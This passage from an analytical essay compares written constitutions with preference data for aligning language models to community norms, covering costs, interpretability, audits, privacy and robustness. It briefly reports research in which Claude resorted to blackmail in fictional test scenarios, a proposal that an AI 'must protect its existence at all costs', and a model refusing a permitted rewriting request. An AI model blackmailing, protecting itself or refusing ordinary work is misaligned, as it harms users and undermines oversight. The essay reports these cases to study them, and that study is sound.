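Demographics again added almost nothing. Describing all of a person's values helped, but both models did better when given a short selection of relevant values and told which to emphasise and which to play down. A long constitution may likewise work less well than a short selection of its principles, and a developer could reduce this problem by showing the model only the principles relevant to each question.

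The last row shows that the results also depend on whether a model applies the written profile it is given. For each value, Poole and Jahanbakhsh used DPO to train a small addition to the model on pairs of answers in which one expressed the value and the other did not. This made the model express the selected values more strongly, and the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.52. The training added no information about the person, since the selected values were the same with and without it. Low scores with a written profile are therefore not enough to show that words left something out.

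The experiment measured whether answers expressed a person's values, not whether the person would have chosen those answers. When people rated a sample of answers from 1 to 6, the selected values scored 4.62 in those written with the short selection and 4.44 in ordinary ones, a small difference. Models also expressed values such as power and achievement less well than they expressed concern for others, probably because earlier training had made them cautious and considerate. A community with competitive or irreverent norms could state them clearly and still find that a model follows them only weakly.

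### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared a carefully written constitution with preference data from the same community. Language models wrote Sorensen and colleagues' profiles and Lin and Wei's summaries, and algorithms selected Spangher and colleagues' criteria. Participants in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study described themselves by answering a standard questionnaire. The models that read these texts were also much weaker than today's best models, which would probably make better use of the texts.

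r/AskHistorians would be a good place to run the missing experiment. Some of its moderators and established contributors could write a constitution, with reasons and borderline examples, while others chose between several hundred pairs of answers that differed in depth, sourcing and style. Researchers could give one copy of a model the constitution, train another on the choices, and use both with a third. They would then test how well each copy predicted the choices of members who had taken part in neither task.

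They could also give the constitution to historians who had never used the forum. If the historians matched the members' choices and the model did not, the text would be adequate and the model would be failing to apply it. If the historians failed too, the moderators could read the cases the historians got wrong and revise the text. The errors that remained after several revisions would be the best available estimate of the norms that members of r/AskHistorians share but cannot state.

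## What each method costs

Running that experiment on r/AskHistorians would take many hours of its members' time, as would either method alone. The work has five stages: gathering the norms, producing labels (judgments about which of two answers is better), training the model, running it, and keeping the norms up to date. Communities that write principles do the most work at the first stage and those that supply preference data do the most at the second, because those are the stages that need people.

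### Members' time

Researchers often recruit participants through Prolific, a platform for paid studies. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour there for PRISM in 2023, and *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026), which compared people with models that interpret images, paid an average of £13.20. *Building the Ipseome* (2026) paid 611 people $1 each for a survey that typically took six and a half minutes, or about $9.28 an hour.

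Live discussion tends to cost more because people have to take part at the same time. For *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025), researchers put 748 people into groups of four and paid each person £9 for about 35 minutes, plus up to £4 in bonuses. The fee allowed for waiting time while a group filled. Polis participants vote separately, so they don't have to wait. If the 1,002 Americans who helped write the public constitution had each received £9, the total would have been about £9,000.

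Forum members are usually unpaid, so their time doesn't appear in a developer's accounts, but it is scarce. The moderators best able to write a constitution for r/AskHistorians also remove its bad answers, so writing one leaves them less time to moderate.

### What a label costs

AI feedback was already cheaper than human feedback in the first published comparisons. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated 6 cents for a model's label and 67 cents for a person's, leaving out the cost of training annotators and setting up the model. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) put the figures at 5 cents and 75 cents, based on a person taking three minutes per label at $15 an hour. In *HRLAIF* (2024), a model labelled nine answers to a prompt for ¥0.32, compared with about ¥150 for human annotators. On maths problems, the model's labels were right only 56% of the time, until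 a more careful procedure raised that to 80% for another ¥0.03 per prompt.

The cost difference between human and model feedback is now larger. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with figures for 2026, puts the cost of a human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and that of a model's judgment at less than a cent.

Current prices support the lower figure. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. The more capable Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10. If a judge model reads 3,100 tokens (a 2,000-token constitution, a question and two answers) and replies with one letter, the judgment costs about 0.03 cents with Haiku and 0.6 cents with Sonnet. Some models favour whichever answer comes first, so a careful developer would ask again with the order reversed,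 which doubles the price.

However, labels from community members, though more expensive, add information about the community. A judge model can only apply the constitution and what it learned in training, so if the constitution leaves out a custom, collecting more AI labels is unlikely to supply it.

A few human judgments can make cheap AI labels more useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as the textbook, mentions methods that combine many biased AI labels with a small amount of good human data. In a simple version, a judge model labels 5,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 80% of them. Members then judge 100 of those pairs and pick the longer answer 12 percentage points less often than the model did on the same pairs. Subtracting that difference gives a corrected estimate of 68%, although its precision depends mostly on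 the 100 human judgments.

### Why only one of these prices is falling

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published with the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another model did it for 0.04 cents. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% per quarter, and the decline slows to 32% per quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

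The 13-fold figure is approximate. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. But recent list prices have also fallen sharply. In July, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model, Luna, by roughly 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). Luna's successor launched in September at 10 cents and did better on benchmarks (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). OpenAI attributes the September cut to running the models more efficiently.

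Human judgments, by contrast, have not become cheaper, because people take about as long to read two answers as they did in 2023 and the rates researchers pay them have not fallen.

### How many judgments a community needs

Suppose a forum wants to know what share of its members prefer sourced answers to a particular question. The number of people it has to ask is

$$n = \frac{z^2 \, p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384.2$$

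or 385 after rounding up. Here $e$ is the margin of error, 5 percentage points, $z$ is the value for 95% confidence, and $p$ is the true share. An even split is the worst case, because $p(1-p)$ is largest at 0.5. If 90% of members agreed, 139 people would be enough. Halving the margin quadruples the number. The ten judgments per prompt that Community Alignment collected for some of its questions give a margin of about 31 points.

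The formula assumes a random sample from a large community. A forum with 500 members could ask 218 of them, since each answer covers a noticeable share of the membership. The formula also assumes independent judgments. If 39 members each compared ten similar pairs, their 390 choices would contain less information than choices by 390 people, because one person's choices resemble each other. If the correlation between one person's choices were 0.1, the 390 choices would contain about as much information as 205 independent judgments.

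A reward model can learn from one judgment on each of several thousand questions, rather than 385 on each, because errors on individual pairs tend to cancel out. Collecting 385 judgments on a question matters when a community wants to settle what its norm is or test whether a finished model follows it.

### Sharing data between communities

Communities can reduce the data they each supply by training a shared model. The statistical idea is to start from the average of all the communities and move towards a community's own answers as they accumulate:

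$$\hat{p}_g = \frac{n \, \bar{y}_g + k \, \bar{p}}{n + k}, \qquad k = \frac{0.25}{\tau^2}$$

In this formula, $\bar{y}_g$ is the share of the $n$ members asked in community $g$ who prefer an answer, $\bar{p}$ is the average across communities, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the communities' true preferences. The 0.25 is the variance of a single yes-or-no judgment when opinion is evenly divided. The other communities' data count as $k$ extra judgments. If $\tau$ is 5 percentage points, $k$ is 100, and a new forum has a good estimate before anyone asks its members. If $\tau$ is 30 points, $k$ is about 3 and sharing data hardly helps.

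Sharing can also mislead when a forum is unusual. Suppose the share of members who prefer long answers varies by 10 points around an average of 50% across forums, so $k$ is 25, but in one forum it is 90%. After 25 of its members have given their views, the estimate for that forum would be about 70%. The forum needs more data than the others to overcome the average, and it also has the most to gain from its own model.

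Few-shot methods such as Zhao and colleagues' network, which needs only 15 or 20 examples from a new group, similarly assume that the new group's preferences correlate with one another in the same way as those of earlier groups. Models' poor predictions for small communities are a reason not to take this for granted.

### A budget for 50 communities

No project has published the full cost of both methods for the same communities, so the following budget is an illustration. It uses the prices above and these assumptions:

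- To write its principles, each community has 40 members propose and vote for an hour, and five members spend ten hours each on drafting and borderline cases. At $15 an hour, these 90 hours cost $1,350.
- Training uses 5,000 pairs per community, a little fewer than Kumar and colleagues had for r/AskHistorians. A shared model uses 500 per community, a number that no experiment has shown to be sufficient.
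- A human label costs $1 and an AI label one cent.
- Sonnet 5.5 writes the two answers in each pair, at 500 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens.
- Members of each community make 385 judgments of the finished model, also at $1 each.

The table leaves out computation for training, and the answers for the final test, which would cost less than $200 altogether.

| Cost for 50 communities (US dollars) | Written principles | Preference data, separate models | Preference data, shared model | Existing votes |
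|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing principles | 67,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels | 2,500 | 250,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| Candidate answers | 2,500 | 2,500 | 250 | 0 |
| Testing by members | 19,250 | 19,250 | 19,250 | 19,250 |
| Total | 91,750 | 271,750 | 44,500 | 19,250 |

Written principles cost about a third as much as separate preference datasets, but which method is cheaper depends mainly on the number of pairs. Below about 1,400 pairs per community, preference data are cheaper. Labels are almost free when they come from existing records, which is why research on Reddit could use more than a million pairs. Someone still has to clean those records, and they have all the faults of votes. A community like the Second Life Project, whose members are returning from prison, has no votes to use.

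The same shortcuts can reduce the cost of written principles. A forum that copied its existing rules would spend nothing on writing, although those rules may predict its moderators' decisions poorly. Communities could also share a draft. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) found in *Reddit Rules and Rulers* that about 72% of the 5,225 subreddits they studied had rules on respect for others and 75% had rules on spam or low-quality content. If a common draft reduced each community's work from 90 hours to 30, written principles would cost $46,750 in total, close to the figure for a shared preference model.

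Harder judgments also cost more to collect. At $15 an hour, a dollar pays for four minutes, which is too short to compare two essays and check their sources. If each pair took 40 minutes, it would cost $10, and the cost of labels for the shared model would rise from $25,000 to $250,000. Drafting principles would cost the same as before, so written principles would again be cheaper for a forum like r/AskHistorians.

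If members volunteer, the two methods cost nearly the same in cash but differ in the hours they require. At four minutes per pair, 5,000 pairs take a community's members 333 hours, compared with 90 for the principles. A further 13-fold fall in AI prices would save less than $5,000 on the written-principles budget, because members' time already accounts for about 95% of it.

### Training and running the model

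The developer normally pays for training. Both methods can end with the same optimisation step, so the computation should cost about the same if they use equal numbers of preference pairs. Training a separate model for each of 50 communities takes 50 training runs, and someone has to store and serve all 50 models. A single model that receives the community's name as input avoids most of this.

A community that puts its constitution in the prompt avoids training, but whoever operates the assistant pays for the model to read that text with every question. Suppose a forum's assistant answers 10,000 questions a month using Sonnet 5.5. Writing 500-token answers costs $50 a month. Reading a 2,000-token constitution each time adds $40, and reading one as long as Claude's constitution (35,000 tokens) would add $700. These amounts quadruple if each question goes through CIP's four steps and every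 step reads the constitution and writes 500 tokens.

Developers can reduce the reading cost by caching, in which the provider keeps the processed text for the next request. Anthropic charges a twentieth of the normal price to reread cached text with Sonnet 5.5, so the $700 could fall to about $35, plus the cost of storing the text. But the cache lasts only five minutes, or an hour at a higher storage price, so a forum that gets one question every two hours would pay full price each time.

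### Revising a sentence or collecting new labels

Encoded norms need regular updates. In Leibmann and colleagues' data, which cover more than five years, a subreddit's set of rules stayed unchanged for 378 days on average. Unwritten norms may change more or less often.

Suppose r/AskHistorians decides to require sources in every answer. Five members could spend two hours each agreeing on the new sentence, at a total cost of $150. A judge model could then relabel the same 5,000 pairs for $50. The relabeling need not take long. Leibmann and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 51,404 forum rules into categories in six hours for $491.39, or about a cent per rule. They first had to label 400 rules by hand, half as examples for the model and half to test it.

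With preference data, the forum would not know which of its old pairs reflected the abandoned norm, because the data doesn't record why members chose one response over the other. Collecting all 5,000 pairs again would cost $5,000. If members could identify the affected tenth of the pairs, replacing them would cost $500. A forum that trains on votes gets new data for free, but has to wait until enough people have voted under the new norm.

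In both cases the developer may have to retrain the model. The developer should also test it again, even if the constitution is only in the prompt, because a new sentence can change answers it was not meant to affect. Another 385 judgments from members would cost $385, which for written principles is nearly twice the combined cost of revising the text and relabelling the pairs.

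## Who can read, check and contest the encoded norms

Before members can revise a norm, someone has to notice that the model has it wrong and work out why. Advocates of written principles claim an advantage here because anyone can read a constitution. Reading the standard is one of three abilities that people call "transparency"; the others are predicting from the standard how the model will behave and getting the standard changed. A community can have one of these without the others. Anyone can read Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, but only Anthropic can amend it. Forum members whose votes train an assistant can influence its behavior but have no standard to read.

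Written principles are clearly easier to read than preference data. A 2,000-token constitution takes less than ten minutes, while 5,000 preference pairs would take hundreds of hours. It is less obvious which method makes a model easier to predict or correct.

### From a list of principles to a decision

To predict a model's choice from a list of principles, a reader also has to know how the model combines them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They divided Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that drafts principles from people's recorded choices, into three roles. A discoverer model proposes the principles. For each pair of answers, an annotator model records whether each principle, taken separately, favours answer A, favours answer B or doesn't apply. An executor then turns these verdicts into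 a final choice. The executor is usually a judge model that reads the whole list and picks an answer, so nobody sees how it weighed one principle against another.

Suppose someone asks r/AskHistorians what year the emperor Honorius died. Answer A is four paragraphs about his reign that cite two books and give the date near the end. Answer B is one sentence giving the date, 423. The forum's constitution has three principles. The last column shows how often each has matched members' past choices when it applied.

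| Principle | Favours | Past accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the answer with more depth | A | 70% |
| Choose the answer that supports its claims better | A | 65% |
| Choose the answer that gets to the point sooner | B | 80% |

Suppose two of a constitution's principles favor response A and a third favors response B. A majority vote picks A. A priority vote follows the applicable principle with the best record, and picks B if that is the third principle. Constitutional AI's original method, which draws one principle at random, picks A two-thirds of the time. All three procedures follow the constitution, which doesn't specify how to combine its principles.

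Clifford and colleagues compared such procedures on three sets of human choices between chatbot answers, using six language models and constitutions of 30 principles. They also tested refining the principles by discarding candidates that rarely apply or are often wrong, and having a model rewrite borderline ones based on where they succeeded and failed.

| Average result on unseen pairs | Original principles | Refined principles |
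|---|---|---|
| Judge model and majority vote pick the same answer | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Judge model matches the human choice | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote matches the human choice | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Two models agree on whether a principle applies | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Two models agree on which answer it favours | 72.2% | 73.0% |

With the original principles, the judge model and the majority vote agreed 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Refining the principles raised agreement to 78%, partly by adding exceptions. One original principle favoured "more specific hashtags", whereas a refined one favoured concrete details except when the user had asked for brevity. A similar exception to the depth principle, for questions that ask for a single fact, would settle the Honorius example.

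Refinement also made the majority vote match people's choices almost as well as the judge model did. A community could therefore replace the judge's hidden weighing with a count that anyone can check, and lose little accuracy. But it should be careful about writing that count as a flowchart. Clifford and colleagues prove that a flowchart reproducing a majority vote over $d$ principles, where $d$ is odd, needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints. For 31 principles that is 32,768, while a fixed order of priority needs only 63. A flowchart short enough to read will tend to put a few principles first, even if counting all of them would match members' choices better.

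Refinement did much less to make models agree about what a principle means. When two models both thought a principle applied, they favoured the same answer 72% of the time with the original principles and 73% with the refined ones. A single model asked twice favoured the same answer only 81% of the time, so much of the disagreement between models comes from individual models being inconsistent. Agreement also depended on the models compared. On the refined principles, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with each other about 80% of the time, while pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, agreed only 65% to 67% of the time. Today's best models might therefore interpret principles more alike, although Clifford and colleagues did not test them.

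Models extracted these principles from the choices of people who were mostly unconnected to each other, so no community wrote them. Different models also found different principles in the same data. On PRISM, DeepSeek's list emphasized empathy and relationships and GPT-4o mini's emphasized practical advice, yet each matched about 66% of unseen choices. Community members who write their own principles know what they meant and can say which should take priority. Their wording might still be ambiguous, and any list needs a procedure for combining its items.

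### How much people's own rules leave open

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) applied some of lawyers' methods for handling ambiguous rules to AI principles. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's first constitution for Claude and had five open-weight models judge whether answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, the models did not all agree in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, one about recognising universal equality and the other about wanting only humanity's benefit, the figure was over 85%.

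Unanimity is a demanding test, because even if each judge independently departed from the usual reading only 15% of the time, all five would agree in just 44% of conversations. But training a model on rules this contested would still be inconsistent, and a member reading them could not be sure how a judge would apply them.

One remedy is to tell every judge how to interpret the text, for example by reading it narrowly or by considering its broader purpose. On the five most disputed rules, such instructions usually reduced disagreement. The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. For this, He and colleagues had one model judge each conversation using 12 interpretive strategies adapted from law, and measured disagreement by the entropy

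$$D = -\sum_y P(y) \log_2 P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of the 12 readings that reached verdict $y$. Entropy is 0 when all the readings agree, 0.41 when one of the 12 dissents, and 1 when they split evenly. A rewriting model reduced the average for a rule about threats to humanity from 0.41 to 0.03, and brought four other rules below 0.1.

But the rewritten rules could differ in substance from the originals. One original rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new version required them only not to promote or condone these things. Most of the seven people who checked the rewrites saw no substantial change of meaning, but a history forum might, because a factual account of Roman slavery that never condemns it complies with the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. He et al. acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what the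 rule-makers intended, so members should approve any rewriting themselves.

Clear rules can also conflict with each other. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge which answer each of the 21 example statements from the American public-constitution experiment favoured in two datasets of human safety judgments. The statements conflicted on 15% to 20% of answer pairs. On the rest, either all the statements that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no statement favoured either. When the statements agreed on an answer, human annotators still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other.

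Buyl and colleagues call this an arbitrary use of the annotators' discretion. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which draws on the theory of interpretation, describes such cases as misreading or ignoring the text. Both descriptions seem unfair to the annotators, who were not working from those 21 statements and may have had good reasons that the statements leave out. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what the statements favoured. The result is better evidence that a short list misses some of what people care about, so members who publish one shouldn't assume it describes how their annotators decide.

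A longer document doesn't remove these problems. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had models write more than 300,000 requests that each forced a choice between two values. In one, a user asked for a paragraph with no caveats, guaranteeing a company's board that moving to the cloud would halve its IT costs. Twelve leading models answered every request, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

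Zhang, Sleight and colleagues then had three judge models read OpenAI's Model Spec and check answers from five OpenAI models. A majority of the judges found fault with all five answers on 0.7% of the requests where the models had answered most alike, and on 9.7% of those where they had differed most. The researchers argue that if five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may contradict each other. They found apparent examples, including a conflict between assuming that users have good intentions and withholding risky information. Some of these failures may instead come from a fault the models share from their training.

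The judges often disagreed about what the Spec required. Any two gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the refusal acceptable because the Spec lets a model push back politely, like a conscientious employee. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it a violation because the Spec allows a model to transform text the user supplies.

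These figures come from requests designed to be difficult, so they don't show how often OpenAI's models break the rules in ordinary use, and OpenAI has since revised the Spec. The Holocaust example also illustrates an advantage of written rules. Each judge cited a passage, so OpenAI could settle the dispute by stating which passage takes precedence. If two reward models disagreed about the same answer, there would be no passage to amend.

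### Auditing preference data

Advocates of preference data can reply that researchers can find out what a dataset rewards. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and took the difference between the two answers in each pair. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes complicated data using a few features at a time, to express each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model then looked at examples of each feature and gave it a name, such as "uses emojis". Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length.

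The features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Reddit users rewarded informal language and jokes, which annotators in PRISM and another dataset disliked, so pooling these datasets would mix contradictory standards.

The first part of this procedure only describes how the answers in each pair differ, so it needs no human choices. A history forum could use it to check whether its candidate answers vary in depth and sourcing before members spend hours comparing them.

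*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from a list of traits. A language model marks which answer in each pair shows a trait more, and the software compares those marks with people's choices. Suppose a trait distinguishes the answers in 60% of pairs, and people prefer the answer with more of it in 65% of those. Agreement beyond chance is $(0.65 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.3$, and multiplying by 0.6 gives a strength of 0.18. A negative strength means people tend to prefer the answer with less of the trait.

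In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, the most rewarded traits were structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16), ahead of factual correctness (0.11). Admitting uncertainty scored −0.05. This would matter to a history forum considering such data, because historians often have to admit that the evidence is thin. On another dataset, human experts rewarded verbosity less (0.30 and 0.32 in two samples) than non-experts (0.37 in both) or GPT-4 Turbo (0.38). The choice of annotator therefore affects what a model learns even when all annotators favor the same traits.

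### What the audits miss

Both methods find correlations, which are not necessarily people's reasons. In Community Alignment, the dataset of deliberately varied answers, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. People may dislike the subject, or they may dislike being advised about it when they asked for something else. Movva and colleagues compared the features they found with explanations that some participants had written. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

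The audits also rely on language models to name features or mark traits, and different models may interpret the same description differently, as Clifford and colleagues found with principles. Findeis and colleagues' standard list cannot include every trait, so a forum would probably have to add some of its own, such as the use of primary sources.

Explaining what an audit has missed is hard. Spangher and colleagues measured how much of people's taste written criteria can capture, then tried to describe the rest. For each task, they collected explanations of 150 texts on which their full model and their written criteria disagreed, and had a model turn the explanations into 16 or 17 new criteria. On other texts, the new criteria made no measurable difference to predictions about stories and slightly worsened predictions about jokes. An auditor could find such criteria reasonable even if they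 did not account for people's choices.

An audit can also accurately describe what a dataset rewards even if the recorded choices did not reflect stable preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of research in which people answered survey questions without having a settled opinion, or changed their answers when the wording changed. In two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's view of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The paper recommends repeating some questions later, rewording them and changing the order of the answers. Those checks would not reveal that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, since each may answer consistently. The paper applies the same criticism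 to constitutions, and members voting on statements could just as easily lack settled views.

Even a sound audit of the data may not describe the finished assistant. Buyl and colleagues estimated how people prioritize principles that conflict, then did the same for models. In one dataset, reward models trained on people's choices ordered only 14% to 21% of pairs of principles differently from people. For the language models trained with those reward models, the figure was 44% to 71%, slightly worse than before the training. The researchers had the language models choose between answers and did not examine what they wrote, so the training may have changed their writing more than their judging. A community should still audit the assistant's own answers as well as the data.

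### Privacy and consent

The two methods expose different things about a community. A constitution need not reveal what any individual thinks, but it can reveal what the group would rather keep private. Under the Second Life Project's constitution, a model should put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer. If the project published the constitution, parole officers could read it. A community might instead publish only part of its constitution or let outsiders inspect it under an agreement, though fewer people could then check the full text.

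Preference data can reveal how individuals chose, especially in small groups. Suppose a forum reports that nine of ten members preferred a frank answer about drug use. One member leaves, and the updated report gives eight of nine. Anyone who knows who left can work out how that person chose, even if the data contains no names. The forum could publish results only for larger groups or add small random errors to the totals, but both precautions make it harder for members to check the data. Auditors checking whether one faction supplied most of the choices also need to link each choice to a person, at least through a code.

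People who propose or vote on principles for a model know what their input is for, as do people who rate a chatbot's answers in a study like PRISM. Reddit users who upvoted a comment in 2015 were helping other readers find it, and few can have expected their votes to train an assistant. Because Reddit publishes only vote totals, researchers who use that data can't ask the voters for permission or remove one person's votes on request. A forum's moderators could announce that future votes will train a model and let members opt out, but only Reddit could apply the opt-outs, since only it knows who cast each vote.

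Withdrawing a contribution is difficult with either method once training is over. Deleting someone's preference pairs doesn't remove their influence from a model already trained on them, and a principle may have passed only because of votes from people who have since left. In both cases, the community would have to recalculate the result and retrain the model. If the constitution is only in the prompt, the community only needs to hold a new vote.

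### Who speaks for the community

Members with time and confidence in writing have the most influence in a drafting group, while those who supply the most choices have the most influence on a preference dataset. If ten enthusiasts each judge 250 pairs, they account for half of a 5,000-pair dataset, no matter how many members judge the rest. The developer can give each member equal weight if the records show who made each choice.

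Giving every participant equal weight may not be right. On r/AskHistorians, a historian who has contributed for years has more claim to define a good answer than a newcomer from the front page, but readers also have an interest in being able to follow the answers. The forum has to decide how much weight each group gets before it collects votes or draft principles, because neither can establish who is entitled to supply them.

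He et al. criticise the American public-constitution experiment for lacking the safeguards of lawmaking, such as elections, judicial review and public records. Participants submitted some unserious or harmful proposals, including one that an AI "must protect its existence at all costs". Organisers have to remove such proposals without also removing sincere but unpopular ones, and members need to see the reasons for each removal to judge whether the organisers succeeded.

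A record of the drafting would also help people interpret the principles. Courts can consult the debates that preceded a law, but Constitutional AI has no equivalent. For example, if supporters of the "least scary" principle had recorded what worried them, the developers could have used that record to decide whether to apply the principle to fiction.

### What a member can do about a mistake

Suppose the assistant on r/AskHistorians answers a question with the unsourced story about Honorius and his chicken, and a member objects. If the forum has a constitution, the member can look for a principle that the answer breaks, and propose an amendment if there isn't one. If a principle exists but the judge model applied it too loosely, moderators can add the case as a precedent. If another principle outweighed it, they can state which takes priority. If the judge model applied the principles correctly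 but the assistant didn't learn from its judgments, the fault lies in training, and editing the constitution won't help.

With preference data, the member has no principle to cite. The developer can search for similar pairs, check which answers they favor, and add new ones, but one new pair among 5,000 will have almost no effect. The member would need many others to judge similar answers, or moderators who could give the correction extra weight. Preference data does help people who know that an answer is wrong but can't explain why, since they can contest it by choosing or writing a better one.

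Either way, someone has to be responsible for responding to complaints. Buyl and colleagues call for human review of how models apply principles, and a process for updating the models in response. Clifford and colleagues suggest flagging cases where different models or procedures produce opposite verdicts, so that people can revise the principles. A forum could combine these ideas by having a panel of moderators rule on members' complaints and flagged cases, and publish its reasons. The developer would then add each ruling to the tests that a new version must pass, so members could check whether a successful complaint had changed the model's behavior.

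The panel could enforce its rulings only where the forum controls the model. If the assistant runs on a commercial model, moderators can change their own instructions and examples, but only the company can change the underlying training or the rules it lets nobody override. The company does not have to accept the forum's ruling unless a contract or law requires it to.

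## How each method holds up under change, error and manipulation

A panel can correct the answers members complain about, but an assistant will mostly face questions nobody has ruled on. Whether it follows the forum's norms on those questions depends on what it learned in training. The norms may also change, some of the principles or labels will be wrong, and some participants may try to skew the result.

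### Questions unlike the training data

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest comparison of the two methods on unfamiliar questions, although its models learned a moderate aversion to risk rather than a community norm. A model with this trait should take a guaranteed $40 over a coin flip for $100, but should prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a guaranteed $5. The researchers wrote constitutions of 8 to 13 statements, such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They put a constitution in the prompt of one copy of a model and trained a second copy, without that prompt, to behave more like the first. They trained other copies on multiple-choice gambles, using either 1,000 worked answers or 600 preference pairs.

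Further tests replaced numerical probabilities with words like "likely", placed the decision inside a longer task, or removed the fixed options. On two Qwen models, the best constitution-trained versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the versions trained on gambles. On two Gemma models, the versions trained on gambles did as well as the constitution-trained versions or better. The Qwen figures also come from the best of 12 constitutions, so they overstate how well the method typically performs.

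When questions had no fixed options, the models trained on gambles often answered in the format they had learned in training and staked the whole budget. The larger constitution-trained Gemma model, by contrast, was too cautious on every question that tested whether it would still take a good bet. Constitution training also unintentionally increased all four models' preference for immediate rewards. On a history forum, a model trained on preference pairs might similarly give sources only when a question resembles those pairs, while a constitution-trained model might write an essay when a user asks only what year Honorius died.

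In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that teaching a model reasons helps it in new situations. They tested Claude in fictional scenarios where it could achieve its goal by misconduct, such as blackmail. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%. Claude did equally well after training on a dataset 28 times smaller, in which it advised users about their own dilemmas. When those answers were not rewritten to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate was 19%.

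Kutasov and colleagues did not train a rival model on preference pairs, so they can't say which method generalises better. They did use the reward model from Claude's ordinary preference training to choose examples, but the result was even worse than 15%. They think the reward model was a poor measure of good conduct in these scenarios, which were unlike the conversations it was trained on. Their overall impression is that teaching principles and showing examples together works best.

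A written standard can also make better use of a few examples. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) compiled written rules from 20 preference pairs, put them in a model's prompt, and compared its answers with those of the same model trained with DPO on 1,000 pairs. Across seven datasets, a judge model preferred the answers written with the rules 75% of the time, excluding ties. The test questions were new but came from the same datasets as the pairs, so the result is better evidence about small samples than about unfamiliar situations.

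### Which principles a trained model follows

Models follow some principles better than others after training. *C3AI* first tested which wordings led a judge model to the answers that people had preferred, using 185 principles and 1,800 conversations. The judge matched people's choices 57.8% of the time on average. Positive wording ("most reliable") raised the odds of a match by 27% compared with negative wording ("least unreliable").

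They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's 58 principles and had a judge compare its answers with those of the untrained version, one principle at a time. The trained model won only 45.5% of these comparisons, so on average it followed the principles slightly less well than before training. It won about 62% on avoiding aggression and on caution over medical advice, but 26% on friendliness and 25% on putting humanity first.

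The researchers conclude that models follow negative principles more easily than positive ones, the reverse of the pattern in people's preferences. However, the lowest-scoring principle (23%), on ethical sensitivity, is negative. The training questions may explain the differences in scores better than the wording does. They came from a dataset about harm, where many questions call for caution and few call for friendliness. For r/AskHistorians, this suggests that a principle requiring depth needs training questions on which depth matters.

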